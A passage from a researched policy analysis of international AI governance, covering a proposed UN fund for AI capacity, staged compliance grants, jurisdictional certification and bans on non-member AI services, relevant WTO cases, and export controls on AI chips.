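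UN News (2026) reported that Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and called it less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In July the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking governments to establish the fund in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The fund remained a proposal in late November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a month before Guterres was due to leave office.

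If the fund raised the full $3 billion and divided it equally among the 92 vulnerable states, each would get about $33 million. That would rent 1,000 chips for little more than a year, or fund the small regulator described above for more than 50 years.

Other money has been slow to arrive as well. Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, list several commitments, including:

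- $400 million for Current AI, which governments, foundations and companies launched in Paris in 2025 to support public datasets and open tools
- $60 billion for an Africa AI Fund, which leaders proposed in Kigali in April 2025
- $7.5 million from Rwanda and the Gates Foundation for a centre working on AI in health, farming and education

The largest fund, the Africa AI Fund, is also the least certain. Nine months after the Kigali announcement, it still existed largely on paper, and nobody had settled who would pay into it, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched a separate "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in February 2026. In October they were still working to move it from launch to delivery, according to UNDP (2026). The UN has a working pooled fund, the Digital Cooperation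 Fund (2026), which has supported its AI dialogue and scientific panel on AI.

None of these plans requires a country to limit AI development to get the money. The proposed Global Fund for AI would choose recipients by need. It could tie later payments to results, but those results would be milestones in building AI capacity, which a country could meet without accepting any restrictions.

A meeting in Barbados in November 2026 came closer to linking help with rules. Guterres called for talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, with support so that every country could apply it, and he wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries basic computing power. Nobody has yet proposed that a country that breaks the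 rules should lose its support.

Governments want this kind of help. Organisers of the UN's July dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, according to ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency. Most other groups ranked safety higher. A coalition that offered only safety would be offering many governments their second choice. No fund has tested whether they would accept limits in return for capacity-building.

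### The objection that the bargain is unequal

A poor state that joined would give up a freedom for decades, while its donors could cut their payments at the next budget. The nuclear regime shows why this worries people. When the IAEA's board withheld support from some Iranian projects in the 2000s, Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and others complained that it was using aid as a political tool. Western diplomats answered that the board could not back projects that might lead to proliferation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Both sides had a point, because a coalition has to be able to withdraw dangerous help, but states are less likely to see a benefit as a right if the board can withdraw it.

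Donors also cut aid for reasons unrelated to the recipient. The UN's model for its AI fund is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. By February 2026 it had been pledged only $11.85 billion of the $18 billion it needed for 2026 to 2028, and nine of its ten leading donors had reduced their contributions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor nation cuts to global health financing affect millions* (2026). A new AI fund can hardly promise stable funding when one of the best-known aid funds was about a third short of what it needed.

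Poorer countries also object to having little say in making the rules, according to a Reuters report that Dunya News carried in September (*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). In Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that small states often get no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. Money doesn't address that complaint, and the two vetoes in the MIRI draft would make it worse.

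The other half of the objection is that paying states to sign doesn't make them comply. A government could ratify the agreement, collect its grant and open an office, but inspect nothing. Iraq and Libya both ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI regulator that inspects nothing may do no harm in a country without chips, but it becomes dangerous when a company looking for a lenient host notices it.

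Defenders of the bargain can reply that an unequal deal may still leave the poorer side better off. A country with no realistic prospect of building a superintelligence gives up very little by promising not to, and it shares in the safety if the halt works. The richest members would pay nearly all the costs. This argument seems right for Bhutan or Benin but is weaker for a country like India, which could hope to build advanced AI. A government that resents the terms may also do only the minimum, even if it benefits overall.

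### Paying for verified steps

Velasco and colleagues compared nine international funds for health, climate, infrastructure and technology, and drew rules from them that address these complaints. No contributor should hold more than 20% of the votes. Donors should commit money for three to five years at a time, and the fund should keep enough in reserve to cover 12 months of expected payments. If contributions followed the UN scale, the United States and China would together supply 42% of the money but have at most 40% of the votes. The coalition could give its fund a separate board on these terms even if the two superpowers kept their vetoes over the limits on AI.

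To discourage empty signatures, a fund can release money in stages. In the procedure that Velasco and colleagues recommend, a country submits a plan, independent experts review it, the fund pays for a first period of usually 12 months, and further money depends on results. Their plan is for building AI capacity, but a coalition could use the same stages for compliance. A three-year grant of $3 million might work like this:

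| Step | Payment |
|---|---|
| The country ratifies and submits a plan | $600,000 |
| It passes the law and staffs a regulator | $600,000 |
| Inspectors confirm that its register of AI chips is accurate | $900,000 |
| The regulator passes unannounced checks for the rest of the period | $900,000 |

A government that signed and then did nothing would get $600,000, a fifth of the total. The first payment can't be zero, because a poor country may be unable to draft the law or hire the staff without money up front. A fund could further reduce the risk of wasting that payment by sending lawyers and equipment instead of cash.

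The third and fourth steps need care. Proving that a country has no hidden cluster is much harder for inspectors than confirming that an office exists. They could test the regulator, for example by posing as a foreign company that wants to rent unregistered chips and seeing whether anyone stops them. The payments should also not reward a country for owning more chips, as some measures of AI capacity would, because every new cluster adds to the inspectors' work.

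Some kinds of help would benefit both donors and recipients. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes findings from the UN's scientific panel that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. A grant to test models in these languages would give a country more reliable tools and its own AI experts. The tests would also reveal safety failures that developers testing mainly in English might miss. Such a grant carries little of the risk of nuclear fuel-cycle aid.

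The evidence for these designs is thin. Velasco and colleagues call their rules hypotheses and know of no published research that systematically compares ways of financing AI capacity in poor countries. The nine funds also pay for things that recipients generally want, such as vaccines, whereas an AI coalition would pay for restraint. The Multilateral Fund is a better precedent because it also paid for restraint, though trade bans operated alongside it.

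## How would a ban on AI services from non-members work, and would trade law allow it?

The ozone treaty backed its fund with bans on trade with non-parties, and an AI coalition could do the same by refusing AI services from non-members. MIRI's team lists import bans among its penalties but doesn't explain how to apply them. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would examine each country's AI rules. Countries that passed could then refuse AI from countries that hadn't.

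### Certifying countries instead of companies

This is jurisdictional certification, and it would work in four steps:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and polices its own companies.
3. The organisation checks the law, and whether the regulator can really enforce it, and grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified countries restrict AI trade with uncertified ones.

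Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which a certified country would require licences for any model that takes more than about 10^24 operations to train, companies that use a lot of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers. The MIRI draft would make training above the same 10^24 threshold illegal. A coalition that wanted a halt could keep the certification system and replace the licence with a prohibition.

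National regulators would oversee the companies because international inspectors inside a leading laboratory would probably learn how to build what they were inspecting. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, though it would still have to punish violations itself. The scheme does not cover AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. This is a serious gap for a halt on superintelligence, because a government could move a forbidden project into its defence ministry and keep its certificate.

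Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, sees an advantage in the system not needing a treaty. A country could be certified on the strength of its rules, much as a country outside the ozone treaty could escape its trade bans by meeting its limits. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already proposed an organisation with the same name, but it would begin as a forum for debate, on the assumption that states would at first refuse to give it binding powers.

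### Optional and compulsory bans

In the basic version of the plan, each certified country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified ones, so some can free ride on others' enforcement. A government can let its companies keep buying a cheap AI model from an uncertified country while its partners keep up the pressure. If several governments do this, little pressure remains.

The strong version makes the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from outsiders would lose its certificate, and the other members would then have to stop buying from it. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem, because governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack present the import ban as one of the standards a country must meet, and think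 a few major players could start the system.

Trager and colleagues concede that the strong version would be harder to launch and could collapse faster. Suppose ten countries adopt it, and nine of them buy 70% of their AI services from the tenth. If the tenth leaves, the other nine must either give up most of the AI they use or leave too. They would probably leave, or quietly go back to the basic version. The strong version therefore gives small members a strong reason to stay, but it depends on the largest supplier wanting to stay.

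### The aviation and shipping models

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well its 193 member countries supervise their airlines. It publishes the results but cannot ground a plane, and national regulators impose the penalties. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of the international standard, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the licences meet the same standard.

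The FAA often applies a milder penalty than a full ban. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which meant Mexican airlines could keep their American routes but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation laws and regained the higher rating in September 2023. This is good evidence that a foreign regulator can get a fairly large country to change its rules by restricting that country's market access. But the FAA was asking for better inspections, which Mexico had its own reasons to want, and Mexico gave up nothing of strategic value.

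Shipping has a similar arrangement. The International Maritime Organization audits countries, and ports elsewhere can detain or turn away ships from those that fail. Ships from compliant countries can also face costly inspections and delays if they have called at a non-compliant port. The penalty therefore reaches companies that merely do business with the offender, which gives them a reason to avoid it.

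Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Engines, radar and pilot training also improved greatly in that time, so the audits explain only part of the safety gains, and how much is unknown.

Both systems also benefit from a physical checkpoint: planes have to land and ships have to dock, and someone at the airport or harbour can refuse them. An AI service can enter a country in several ways, most of which have no such checkpoint.

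### What would count as a foreign AI service?

| What the customer gets | Who could block it | The easiest way around |
|---|---|---|
| An app or website, such as a chatbot | App stores and internet providers | A virtual private network (VPN), which hides where the user is |
| A paid interface, through which a company's software sends questions to a model abroad | Payment firms, cloud firms and auditors | A reseller in a third country |
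| Downloaded weights, which the customer runs on its own servers | Download sites and procurement offices | A copy under another name |
| A product containing AI, such as a car with foreign driving software | Customs officers and product regulators | False or missing paperwork |

The coalition would also have to decide what makes a service foreign. It could base this on the developer's nationality, where the model was trained, or where it runs.

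Place of operation is the easiest to check, but a ban based on it would let through much of what the coalition wanted to stop. In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that the company forbade its employees to use DeepSeek's app. At the time, Microsoft's cloud was selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model. A rule based on place of operation would treat the app as Chinese and the cloud version as American.

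A company's nationality is clear enough, but a model's can be harder to determine because developers build on one another's work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, that it had trained further on answers from its own model, R1. A month later the American start-up Perplexity retrained R1 and published the result as "R1 1776". If the United States were a member and China were not, a ban based on the last developer's nationality would block the modified Llama but admit the modified R1.

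Trager and colleagues base the test on where a model was trained, so any AI that goes into a product must come from a certified jurisdiction. This suits a safety agreement because dangerous capabilities are created during training. But a file of weights doesn't show where the model was trained. A Chinese company can also rent chips in Malaysia, so its model could pass this test if Malaysia were certified and China weren't.

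The timber trade has a partial solution. A certified plank looks the same as any other, so the Forest Stewardship Council's scheme requires records that trace the wood from the forest to the shop. An AI coalition could have each supervised cluster sign a record of every large training run, together with a digital fingerprint of the finished weights. Members would then admit only models with a complete set of records. This would automatically exclude a renamed copy, which would have no records. It would also exclude thousands of harmless models from universities and hobbyists, unless the coalition exempted small models and found a way to confirm that they were small.

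### Who would do the blocking?

The easiest way to start enforcing a ban is through large companies. In 2024 the US Congress told app stores and hosting firms to stop carrying TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, unless its owner sold it, with fines of up to $5,000 per user. Apple and Google complied in January 2025 by removing the app, but restored it less than four weeks later, after the Trump administration assured them that they would face no penalty.

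A narrow ban on products is also possible. A rule that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 bars carmakers from selling cars, starting with the 2027 model year, whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies with close links to China or Russia. Carmakers have to trace their suppliers and declare that their cars comply, and the department doesn't expect customs officers to examine the software. This can work because there are few carmakers, they already keep detailed records, and they have a lot to lose by lying.

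Resellers are harder to catch because a broker in a third country could buy access to a banned model and sell the model's answers under its own name to customers inside the coalition, who might not know where they came from. Similar evasion already happens in the other direction. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of leading American models. A coalition could require resellers to disclose which model answers each request, but it would have to audit them to verify the disclosures.

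A ban would be least effective against downloaded weights, because once someone has a copy, the developer supplies nothing further and there is no later transaction to block. The committee's chairman and his co-author note that users can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They add that these derived versions are far harder to find than a piece of telecoms equipment.

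### What happened when governments restricted DeepSeek?

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, and several governments restricted it within weeks. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems in February, and the Czech Republic did the same in July. South Korea suspended new downloads in mid-February over privacy, but existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed in late April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

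The South Korean case is a small success for this kind of pressure, because the company changed its behaviour to get back into the market. But it did so by rewriting its privacy policy, which is much easier than giving up a research programme.

The United States took longer to act nationally. The Department of Homeland Security issued an order in July 2026 and published it on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products and third-party products developed using DeepSeek. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to national security systems. The stated reason was that government employees might transfer sensitive data to China (Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, 2026). Beijing responded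 that Washington was stretching the idea of national security (Mehrotra, *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies*, 2026).

The order's clause on third-party products is the closest thing so far to the supply-chain rule that Trager and colleagues want, but it is also the hardest part of the order to carry out. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls these products a major tracking challenge and notes that the order does not cover private and personal use.

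An earlier Italian case better shows how people respond when a government blocks an AI service they like. In late March 2023, the same data protection authority forced OpenAI's ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of Italian programmers with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe, using more than 8,000 accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools for getting around internet blocks much more. The ban briefly disrupted users' work, and they then evaded it. Programmers are unusually good at evading blocks, so the general public might have done so less.

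### American companies and Chinese weights

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. None of the DeepSeek restrictions had applied to these companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reviewed parts of the report and found no accusation in them that any of the three had broken the law.

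Airbnb runs modified versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises around 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

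The House Homeland Security Committee found that the models were being adopted because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The growth suggests that restrictions on government offices have little effect on the wider market, though it doesn't show that bans fail, since nobody had banned private use. Even naming a developer as a security risk may have little effect. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to it, but anyone can still download its newest model, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology considers the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks.

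The chairmen compare Chinese AI models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms manufacturers. A House committee warned about the companies in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress eventually had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen warn that removing Chinese models later could also take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

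Some in Congress would rather compete with Chinese models than ban them. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This would do nothing to bring China into an agreement, but it could make a later ban much less harmful to American companies.

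### Who would feel the pressure?

An import ban hurts an outside state only to the extent that its companies sell to coalition members. Suppose a holdout's AI companies earn $2 billion a year from customers in member states and make 25 cents of profit on each dollar. If the ban stops 70% of those sales, the companies lose $1.4 billion in revenue and $350 million in profit each year. In a country with an economy of $1 trillion, the lost revenue is 0.14% of output. The companies would protest, but the loss would matter little to a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant.

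A ban on AI services puts much less trade at stake than a tariff on all goods. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, this makes b − c smaller and the tipping point higher. In their harder experiment, b − c was 1, and all four other countries had to join before the fifth would. If an AI-only ban reduced b − c to 0.5, the tipping point would be 2 + 3/(2 × 0.5) = 5. Nobody would join, because each country has only four partners.

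A ban may not reduce a developer's sales if its model has open weights. Airbnb was using Qwen for free, so a ban would have disrupted Airbnb without costing Alibaba any payments from it. This may be changing, as the committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A coalition can threaten the sales of a developer that has paying customers abroad. The Chinese government also wants its open-source AI to have international influence, which a ban could reduce even if no company lost revenue.

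The United States is probably the country most exposed to such a ban, since its companies sell the leading closed models around the world. Under the MIRI plan it would be a founding member, so the ban would not apply to it. Refusing American AI would be one of the few ways a coalition of middle powers could hurt American companies directly, but the coalition's own hospitals, banks and programmers rely on those companies. A ban would put no pressure on a small country that sells no AI, whoever imposed it.

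Extending the ban to goods that contain AI from non-members, or were designed with it, would put far more trade at risk. South Korea seems to have worried about a rule like this in the ozone treaty, though the parties later found the rule too hard to enforce. A vague threat of a broad ban might therefore work for a while, but a government that remembered the ozone case could doubt that the ban would be enforced and refuse to give in.

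A ban would also hurt the coalition's own users. DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model that it had built into a larger system. Other companies would lose a cheap option and might pay more for the remaining ones, because domestic developers would face less competition. Those developers would therefore have a strong incentive to lobby for the ban, whether or not it made anyone safer.

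Under a halt, these drawbacks would grow every year, because models inside the coalition would stay roughly where they were while any developers still working outside it kept improving theirs. As the gap widened, people would be more tempted to smuggle in a better model. A ban would be easiest to tolerate at the beginning, when outside services were no better than those at home.

For legitimate companies, though, a ban looks enforceable. DoorDash could count the Chinese model families it uses, and a listed company is unlikely to lie to an auditor about which model it uses to answer customers. The coalition can therefore mostly deny outsiders paying business customers, but it can't keep foreign models off every computer in its member states. In September and October 2026, an attacker reportedly broke into several South Korean banks using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model,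 and an import ban would not have stopped such an attacker.

### The WTO's starting point: treat all members alike

Nearly every country belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members. Its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would cover chatbots and paid interfaces, while its General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) would cover cars and other goods that contain AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge some debate about whether these agreements cover AI at all, but earlier WTO rulings have applied old commitments to new technologies.

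The GATS duty of most-favoured-nation treatment requires each WTO member to treat services from any other member no worse than like services from any other country. If Germany admitted a French chatbot and refused a similar Brazilian one because Brazil had no certificate, Brazil would have an obvious complaint. Germany could reply that a service from a well-regulated country isn't "like" one from an unregulated country. The law on this is unsettled. Argentina once imposed extra burdens on services from countries that didn't share tax information, and Panama complained. A WTO panel found discrimination, but in 2016 the Appellate Body, which then heard appeals, reversed the finding because the panel hadn't properly established that the services were alike.

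The separate duty to grant market access applies only in sectors that a WTO member has promised to open. Many members promised to open computer services in the 1990s, before anyone sold access to a language model, so lawyers would argue over whether those promises cover AI.

Purchases that governments make for their own use are exempt from both duties. An order like the one on DeepSeek therefore raises few problems under the GATS, though a separate procurement agreement binds the members that have signed it. But a coalition that extended its ban to private customers would need an exception.

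### Three cases

In *US–Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 that American federal laws kept its online betting companies from serving customers in the United States. The Appellate Body decided in 2005 that the United States had opened its market to gambling, apparently by accident, when it promised access for "other recreational services". It held that a complete ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero, which broke that promise. The same reasoning would apply to a complete ban on foreign AI services in any sector that a member had opened.

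The United States also relied on the general exceptions, which permit measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect morals and public order, and that the United States did not have to negotiate with Antigua first. But a member must also apply such measures without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. The United States hadn't shown that it treated foreign and domestic suppliers equally, because another American statute seemed to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. An AI coalition would have the same problem if it licensed training runs at home and banned the products of equally safe runs abroad.

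**US–Shrimp.** This case concerned goods, but it comes closest to jurisdictional certification. Shrimp nets drown sea turtles unless they have a trapdoor through which the turtles can escape. The United States banned shrimp from any country that it had not certified as protecting turtles about as well as it did itself. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled that the aim was legitimate, as the GATT allows measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, but that the United States had applied the law unfairly:

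- It insisted on essentially the American programme, whatever the conditions in other countries.
- It refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used the approved nets.
- It negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the four that complained.
- It gave Caribbean and western Atlantic countries three years to adapt and others only four months.
- It gave rejected countries no hearing and no written reasons.

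The United States then agreed to certify any programme that was comparably effective, and kept the ban. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001. A country may therefore make access to its market depend on another country's rules, as long as it is flexible, negotiates in good faith and explains its decisions.

The objection about individual boats is especially difficult for an AI coalition. By the same logic, a laboratory in an uncertified country should be able to sell its services if it accepts the coalition's inspectors and follows its rules. This would be fair to the laboratory, but it would also remove the pressure on its government to join, because the country's companies could qualify one by one while the state stayed outside. Making a ban comply more closely with trade law therefore makes it less effective at recruiting states.

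Trager and colleagues think that their restrictions would probably pass the WTO's test of necessity, which weighs how important the aim is, how far the measure serves that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would do. Preventing a catastrophe would rank very high on importance, but the other parts are less certain. A complainant could argue that the ban achieves little because of the copied weights, or that testing each model would be a milder alternative. The coalition could answer that today's tests don't reliably show whether a model is dangerous. No panel has ruled on such an argument.

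**Russia–Traffic in Transit.** The WTO agreements also let a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in wartime or another emergency in international relations. In 2016 Russia required Ukrainian trucks and trains crossing its territory to Kazakhstan to go through Belarus under seal, and it barred some goods entirely. Ukraine complained, and Russia argued that only Russia could judge its own security. In 2019 a panel rejected that argument and held that WTO judges can decide whether an emergency exists, which means something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or heightened tension between states. Once one exists, the member has wide freedom to choose its response, so long as the measure has a plausible connection with its security. The panel still ruled for Russia because of the conflict with Ukraine since 2014.

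The decision would help a coalition against a country that was openly racing to superintelligence, at least if relations had broken down as a result, but much less against a peaceful country that hadn't joined. In 2022, panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they saw no emergency of the required kind, so a general worry about the future is unlikely to be enough.

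A coalition could defend the restrictions more easily under trade law if the UN Security Council ordered them, because the WTO agreements allow members to carry out their duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. The United States and China could use their permanent seats to propose the order, though Britain, France or Russia could veto it.

The coalition could also ask the WTO to waive its rules for the ban. Members of the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep rebel groups from selling diamonds, may trade rough diamonds only with other participants, and in 2003 the WTO granted a waiver for this restriction. The precedent is encouraging, but few governments wanted to defend the trade in conflict diamonds. The WTO normally decides by consensus, so a holdout country could block a waiver that threatened its AI industry.

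### Who could enforce a ruling in 2026?

A country that won its case before a WTO panel might still get nothing, because the losing government can appeal to a body that doesn't function, and the case stops there. The Appellate Body has lacked the three judges it needs since December 2019 because the United States refuses to let the WTO replace departing members. It has blocked their selection at least 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Brewster's *Trade Law in an Era of Geopolitical Rivalry* explains that the WTO therefore cannot restrain the use of the security exception, which members once rarely invoked and now invoke often. Only Brazil, Canada and China have brought cases against the tariffs of Trump's second term, and Brewster expects the United States to block any ruling it loses.

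Other WTO members have set up a substitute appeals system, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, in which they accept binding appeals before arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement grew to 62 WTO members, which account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The European Union, China, Japan, Britain and Brazil take part, but the United States does not. Talks on repairing the whole dispute settlement system have gone on since 2022, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

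The same import ban would therefore expose some coalition members to more legal risk than others. If Brazil stayed out of an agreement led by the United States and China, it could take China to a binding appeal, but the United States could prevent a final ruling in the case against it. A coalition centred on the European Union would have more reason to write its ban carefully.

Even a binding ruling has limited force. The WTO can allow the winner to retaliate, but it can't order a member's app stores to do anything, and a small country has little to retaliate with. After the United States failed to comply in the gambling case, Antigua asked to withhold $3.4 billion a year in trade concessions. The arbitrators allowed it $21 million. A large economy could retaliate without waiting for the WTO's permission, so a coalition that banned its AI services would probably worry more about counter-tariffs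 than about a WTO ruling.

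## How much pressure can a coalition exert by withholding AI chips?

Refusing to export AI chips would affect far more countries than an import ban, because almost every country has to buy its chips abroad. An import ban hurts only countries that sell AI services to the coalition. Withholding chips would also reduce the gain from free riding, because a country short of chips can expect less from unrestricted development. In the harder version of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, cutting that expected benefit (α) from 5 to 3 would reduce the number of other countries that had to join first from four to three.

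### Who controls the supply?

Nvidia and a few other companies, mostly American, design the chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. TSMC also joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply it with data quickly. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, identifies fabrication, lithography and memory as the main chokepoints. The memory shares in this table come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026).

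| Step | Leading companies | Home | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | About half of AI chips sold, and over 66% of computing capacity, by late 2025 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Nearly all |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | All |
| Memory | SK hynix and Samsung | South Korea | 50% and 33% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
| Memory | Micron | United States | 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 |

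Memory, the last item in the table, made up 63% of what the big American designers spent on chip components by late 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts five states that would have to cooperate to withhold AI chips: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which supplies silicon wafers and other specialised inputs. That is few by the standards of arms control. Each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one.

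The United States matters most because it also claims authority over chips that foreign companies make with American technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the United States kept the worldwide reach of this claim in November 2026.

A coalition of middle powers would have much less to withhold. The European Union and India, which could start the middle-power agreement by themselves, control ASML's machines but little chip fabrication or memory production. Stopping the sale of new machines would take years to have much effect, because TSMC would keep using the ones it has. If Taiwan and South Korea joined, the coalition could cut off most new American chips, but both rely on the United States for their defence. The United States would also keep its existing chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's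 AI compute has ended up there and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

China would also have to be in the coalition, or it might eventually supply chips to other holdouts. Its leading chip designer, Huawei, increasingly relies on Chinese factories, though Chinese AI companies currently want more chips than Huawei can make.

### Denial and conditional access

A supplier can withhold chips to slow a rival down (denial) or to win a commitment from a buyer (conditional access). Denial may continue whatever the rival promises. Conditional access works only if the buyer knows what it has to do and believes it will then receive the chips.

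Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is the most developed plan for conditional access. Under the plan, an International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and check whether states met them. Compliant states could import advanced AI chips in large quantities, and the parties would refuse to export them to anyone else. Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without international safeguards. A state that lost access could regain it by complying.

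The plan has four phases:

1. Suppliers give each chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry.
2. They document each transfer, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips, possibly including location checks or remote shutdown.
4. Parties withhold chips from states outside the agency's safeguards.

The registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The controls would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, so an excluded country could still buy ordinary phones and computers. Belfield expects suppliers to support the plan because none would want to equip a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules.

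Belfield leaves recruiting until the fourth phase because parties can't credibly withhold chips they can't track. That delay would give states outside the coalition years to stockpile chips or find other suppliers. He doubts that stockpiling would help them for long, because chips go out of date quickly. He also concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, could look as unfair as the nuclear treaty, and might antagonise China. He responds that existing American controls cut China off, whereas his agreement would give it a way to regain access.

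### The American record since 2022

Only the United States has withheld AI chips on a large scale. It began by denying them to China, and its policy has since changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits |
| December 2024 | It restricts high-bandwidth memory |
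| January 2025 | It issues a tiered rule covering the whole world |
| April 2025 | It restricts the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits |
| May 2025 | It announces that it won't enforce the tiered rule |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restrictions, after which China limits H20 imports itself |
| December 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will allow sales of the more powerful H200 |
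| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts remote access and formally withdraws most of the tiered rule |

The tiered rule came closest to the conditional access an AI coalition might offer, with chips as the reward for a formal commitment. It left the United States and 18 allies and partners almost unrestricted, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained cut off. Most other countries got a limit of about 50,000 advanced chips over several years, which a government could double by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Industry and several allies protested, and the new administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with most of it, so it is unknown how many governments would have signed.

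The rule in force since 19 November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which stops an operator from splitting a large customer across several sites. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Because operators will want newer chips later, that threat gives Washington influence over chips it has already allowed to be exported.

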